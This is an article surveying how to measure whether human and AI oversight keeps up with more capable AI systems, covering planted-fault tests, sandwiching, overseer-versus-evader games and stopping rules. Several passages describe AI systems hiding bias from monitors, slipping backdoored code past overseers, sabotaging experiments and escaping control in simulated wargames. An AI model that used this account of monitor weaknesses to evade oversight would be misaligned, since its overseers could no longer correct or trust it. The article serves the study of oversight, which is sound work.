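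Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* how a weak monitor could influence a stronger system by setting its permissions or rewards. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that people with their own aims act as the designer wants. In their model, the best action equals a value θ that the monitor cannot observe. The stronger system knows θ but prefers the action θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The monitor can observe *b*, for example by reading the system's reasoning.

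The system's own payoff from action *a* is −(*a* − θ − *b*)². Suppose the monitor adds a reward of −2*ba*. The system's total payoff is then highest when it takes the right action, *a* = θ, and the monitor doesn't need to know what that action is. Bergemann and colleagues prove a stronger result, in which the monitor may be biased too. The designer can offer the monitor a set of reward schedules such that the one the monitor prefers always leads the stronger system to take the action that people want.

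The calculation works because the model specifies exactly how the system weighs its own aims against the reward. Nobody can yet measure that weighting in a real AI system, and a system might not reveal its bias in its written reasoning.

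## Measuring whether oversight keeps up with capability

A check that catches most of the faults in one model's output may catch far fewer in the next model's. The decline won't be clear from the number of warnings, so anyone who relies on a check has to measure its miss rate and remeasure it when the model changes.

### Planted faults

A planted fault is an error that testers put into output to see whether reviewers find it. The testers know how many faults they planted, so they can count how many the reviewers miss. Anthropic used this method to test how often people block a dangerous command.

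In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it had a planted fault that made automatic checks fail, and sometimes it had one that passed them. Participants readily identified the faults that caused a visible failure but often missed the silent ones, even when they were highly confident. Some had run only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the fault but misread it.

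A test made up of faults that trigger an error message would therefore make reviewers look better than they are, and so would asking them how sure they feel.

### What 60 planted faults can show

Suppose that reviewers find 54 of 60 planted faults. Their detection rate is 90 per cent, so their miss rate is 10 per cent. With so few faults, luck has a large effect on the result. One common formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval is

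(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the share found, *n* is the number of planted faults and *z* is 1.96. Here the interval runs from about 80 to 95 per cent. The reviewers could be missing one fault in 20 or one in five.

Even finding all 60 planted faults would not prove that reviewers miss nothing, since reviewers who miss about 4.9 per cent of faults would still find all 60 about 5 per cent of the time. As a rule of thumb, if reviewers find all *n* planted faults, the upper limit on their miss rate is about 3/*n*. To show that they miss fewer than one fault in 1,000, they would have to find all of about 3,000 planted faults.

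Detecting a change between two models also takes a large test. If the detection rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent after an upgrade, a company needs about 200 planted faults per model for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. These calculations assume independent faults. A test made up of sixty variations on one mistake measures little more than whether the reviewers recognise that mistake.

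### Why real faults may be harder to find

A test with planted faults can include only faults that somebody has thought of. Planting a fault in finished work may also leave traces, such as a comment that no longer matches the code. Frequent planted faults may keep reviewers more alert than they are in ordinary work.

Faults also become harder to find when a more capable model makes them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge each other's answers to problems with known solutions. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 per cent of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Testing a check on an old model's faults could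 therefore make it look much more effective than it would be on a new model's.

Testers can select harder faults, as the CriticGPT team did by using only ones that an existing AI reviewer sometimes missed. They can also collect mistakes in existing reasoning and have people label them. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, provides such a collection for testing oversight methods. But any such collection contains only errors that somebody could recognise.

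### Looking back at defects that got through

Companies can also learn from defects found after review. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies keep records on random samples of AI output, including code changes and analyses of experiments. For each item, the company would record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects it had, how serious they were and when they were found. The company could then compare defect rates at different levels of review. If defects become more common at the same level of review, the output probably needs more review.

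Suppose reviewers find 40 defects in one quarter's code and ten more appear over the next three months. The reviewers caught at most 80 per cent of the defects. If another ten appear by the end of the year, that maximum falls to 67 per cent. A recent quarter can therefore look better than an older one only because the defects its reviewers missed have had less time to appear, so the company should compare quarters after the same amount of time has passed since each one.

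A defect that nobody ever finds counts as a success for the reviewers. Defects are also easier to define in code than in a scientific analysis, where reasonable people may disagree. People may also review the riskiest work most closely, which could make close review look ineffective when compared with lighter review.

Chan and colleagues consider this the most demanding of the oversight measures they recommend to companies. They also propose testing whether a company's oversight catches an AI system that testers have told to sabotage experiments. That test measures how well the company detects sabotage but not how often a model would attempt it without being told to.

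### Sandwiching

Sandwiching tests whether people can oversee a model that knows more than they do. Researchers choose a task that the model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work from the model without help from the experts, who grade the result only at the end. A method that repeatedly succeeds under these conditions might also work when no expert can grade the result.

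Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in 2022, after Cotra proposed the idea. People could chat with a language model while they answered multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from specialised exams. Others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes to answer each one.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
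| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individuals using the model closed about 55 per cent of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions, and 63 per cent on the story questions. But when the combined votes reached the highest possible confidence, they were still wrong on 19 per cent of the exam questions and 12 per cent of the story questions.

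The experiment was small and easier than the full procedure. Each task had five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each because that person did better alone than the model did. Existing answer keys replaced the experts. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. In real oversight, they would have to judge which ways worked without seeing the answers.

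A later study casts doubt on how much the participants were overseeing the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the 2022 data and found that people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly. Some may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person can't spot the model's mistakes, but it stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

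Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each person answered four questions, chosen so that an older OpenAI model's first answer was right on exactly three. After talking to the model, participants were right 71 per cent of the time, less than the 75 per cent they would have scored by accepting every first answer. Half of them had first read arguments for both options, which helped when the model was wrong but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. In a second study, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

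An oversight method should therefore have to be more accurate than simply accepting all the model's answers. Researchers should also report its accuracy on the model's wrong answers separately, because someone who accepts every answer scores 75 per cent overall in this test but catches no errors.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to a task without a single right answer. A user who knows little about software development works with a model on a document describing what a program should do. An expert who took no part in the work then judges how well the document reflects what the user wanted. This is closer to real work than a multiple-choice exam, but the result depends on how well the expert understands what the user wanted.

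### Overseers and overseen systems as players

Engels and colleagues tried to predict how oversight will fare as the capability gap grows. They treat it as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it, and rate the players as chess players are rated. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent of the time.

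Each model played both roles against the others, so it had two ratings in every game, one for each role. Engels and colleagues compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat while the model is too weak to play, rise in a straight line as its general ability grows, and level off when further ability no longer helps. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses, for example, will always draw. The ratings roughly followed this pattern in a simple counting game.

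They then studied four games that resemble oversight. The last column of the table gives the estimated success rate of oversight if the overseen system's general rating were 400 points above the first overseer's.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through discussion | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
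| Debate | Choose between two opposing arguments | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden behaviour in a program | Attackers improve much faster than overseers | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | Overseers improve, escaping systems barely change | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks best, but a judge who guesses is right 50 per cent of the time, while a random overseer in the other games almost never wins. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often mainly because their backdoors were more likely to work. They were no better at getting a working backdoor past the overseer.

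### Chains of overseers

A weak trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee a stronger one still. Splitting the capability gap into smaller steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

An invented example shows when adding steps helps. Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings, and that the target is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. If overseers have a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability, a single step succeeds 50 per cent of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and the chance that both succeed is 58 per cent. With three equal steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 56 per cent. Without this advantage, a single step succeeds 9 per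 cent of the time, and the chance that two steps both succeed is only 6 per cent.

Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in this second case. In general, they find that longer chains help when the game favours overseers and the capability gap is large. The success rates in the table already use the best number of steps for each game, so adding more overseers would not raise them.

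Repeating the process adds risk. If oversight fails in 1 per cent of rounds and each failure is permanent, the chance of having avoided failure drops to half after 69 rounds.

### From games to real work

These percentages do not predict how well a company's code review would work. The models tried to get past oversight because Engels and colleagues had told them to. The models' backdoors were often obvious to people, whereas a real one could be spread across several files. The calculation for chains also assumes that each step is independent. In practice, an overseer might pass on a flaw to the model it helps to train, which might overlook the same flaw.

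Later results suggest that a model's general ability is an unreliable guide to how well it oversees. Zhou and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems were also steadily better at checking answers to problems of medium difficulty. But on hard mathematics problems, checking accuracy levelled off at about 65 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A line fitted to the medium problems would therefore greatly overestimate accuracy on the hard ones. The models tested are now old, so newer ones may level off only on harder problems.

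*ReplayRCA* (2026) measures how much a supervisor helps an agent that is still working, using replayed runs to estimate the effect of each intervention. As supervisors, Gemini 3.8 Flash improved the results by 29.1 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, by 27.5, after a deduction for interruptions. The difference was not significant. GPT-6.1 Sol was at least six points below both, even at its highest effort setting. Gemini and DeepSeek also wrote the most reasoning at each checkpoint, about six to nine times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, which may explain part of their lead.

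*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested whether nine models could block requests that contained the wrong kind of value for a field. A program of about 20 lines achieved the best possible score, but the models stayed near chance, on average 39.1 points below that score. The shortfall showed no clear link to capability, although a sample of nine models could reveal only a very strong link. When told what to compare, the same models were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time.

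These studies show that a rating gap alone can't predict whether oversight will work on a new task. The overseer's instructions and the amount of reasoning it does may matter as much as its general ability, and a company can improve the instructions and allow more reasoning without a better model. None of the studies repeated the four games, so they don't refute the results of Engels and colleagues.

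### When no expert knows the answer

All of these tests rely on someone knowing the right answer. If a model's work goes beyond what any expert can judge, no one has an independent answer key for grading the overseer. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that only areas with formal rules, such as proofs, running programs and games, currently have reliable checks that take few resources to run and that a model can't learn to exploit.

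One way to measure oversight is to test it on difficult problems with checkable answers. Testers could show overseers a model's argument about the factors of a huge number, withhold the factors, and then compare the overseers' verdicts with the correct answer. This gives an exact miss rate on work that no expert could do unaided. But a check that works on such problems may fail on work whose answers are harder to verify, such as a pension forecast.

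Later outcomes are closer to what people want to know. A forecast of next quarter's unemployment can be scored within months, even if the forecaster is far more capable than any expert. However, an overseer who is good at judging these forecasts may be bad at judging 20-year ones, and the model will be long out of date by the time those can be scored.

Researchers can also compare independent methods. Suppose that one method finds 30 faults in a body of work, another finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The first method found 12 of the second's 20 faults, or 60 per cent. If it found 60 per cent of all faults, there are

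30 × 20 / 12 = 50

faults in total. The two methods found 38 different faults between them, so about 12 remain. This calculation needs no answer key for the work as a whole, but it fails if the methods share blind spots. Two similar AI reviewers would mostly find the same faults, and the large overlap would make the total look too small. Each reported fault also has to be real, which may be impossible to confirm when no expert understands the work.

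Yin and colleagues partly avoid needing an answer key by having specialists rule out options in their own fields. They can also combine many such judgements with a few complete answers for a more precise estimate. The method helps when the experts know enough between them, but not when a model has surpassed them all.

Agreement is often the only one of these substitutes available before someone has to act on an answer that can't be checked. It is also the easiest to get for the wrong reasons, so it deserves more weight when the methods that agree have already done well on checkable problems and short-term forecasts.

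### What a stopping rule would look like

A stopping rule defines in advance what test result would make a company stop using an AI system or restrict what it may do. It has to include the measure, the minimum result, the size of the test and the consequence of failing. Chatrath and colleagues offer a template for the test. They use one set of cases to set a policy for which outputs a person must review, then test that policy, unchanged, on new cases. The agent qualifies only if the new results statistically support the required reliability.

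A company might require the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for its detection rate to be at least 85 per cent. It would fail if it found 54 of 60 planted faults, because the interval starts at about 80 per cent. It would just pass if it found 180 of 200, although the detection rate is 90 per cent in both cases. Such a rule makes the company prove that its oversight works, and a small test can't do that unless the result is nearly perfect.

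The rule also has to limit repeated attempts. A system whose true detection rate is exactly the minimum passes such a test about 2.5 per cent of the time. If the company can try ten times and keep the best result, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 22 per cent.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method that makes an agent more cautious after each observed failure and less cautious after safe actions, which keeps the long-run failure rate near a chosen target. In the paper's experiments, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was trying to cause harm. But the method treats an undetected failure as a safe action, so it may then make the agent less cautious.

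*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers use an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when it needs fewer approvals. A stopping rule would also have to restore those approvals when performance falls.

No leading AI company is known to have published a stopping rule based on how well its oversight works. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have reported measures such as how often people intervene in an agent's work, but neither has said what value would trigger limits. Proposals to pause development have instead used conditions such as dangerous capabilities, evidence of misalignment or caps on computing power.

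Choosing the number is part of the difficulty. One researcher in a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite said that the more concrete a limit on automated AI research becomes, the less closely it follows the risk people are worried about. A minimum detection rate has this weakness too, since a company could meet it by planting faults that are easy to find. Failing a comprehension audit would have a clear consequence, but such audits test what staff understand, not how many faults their checks miss.
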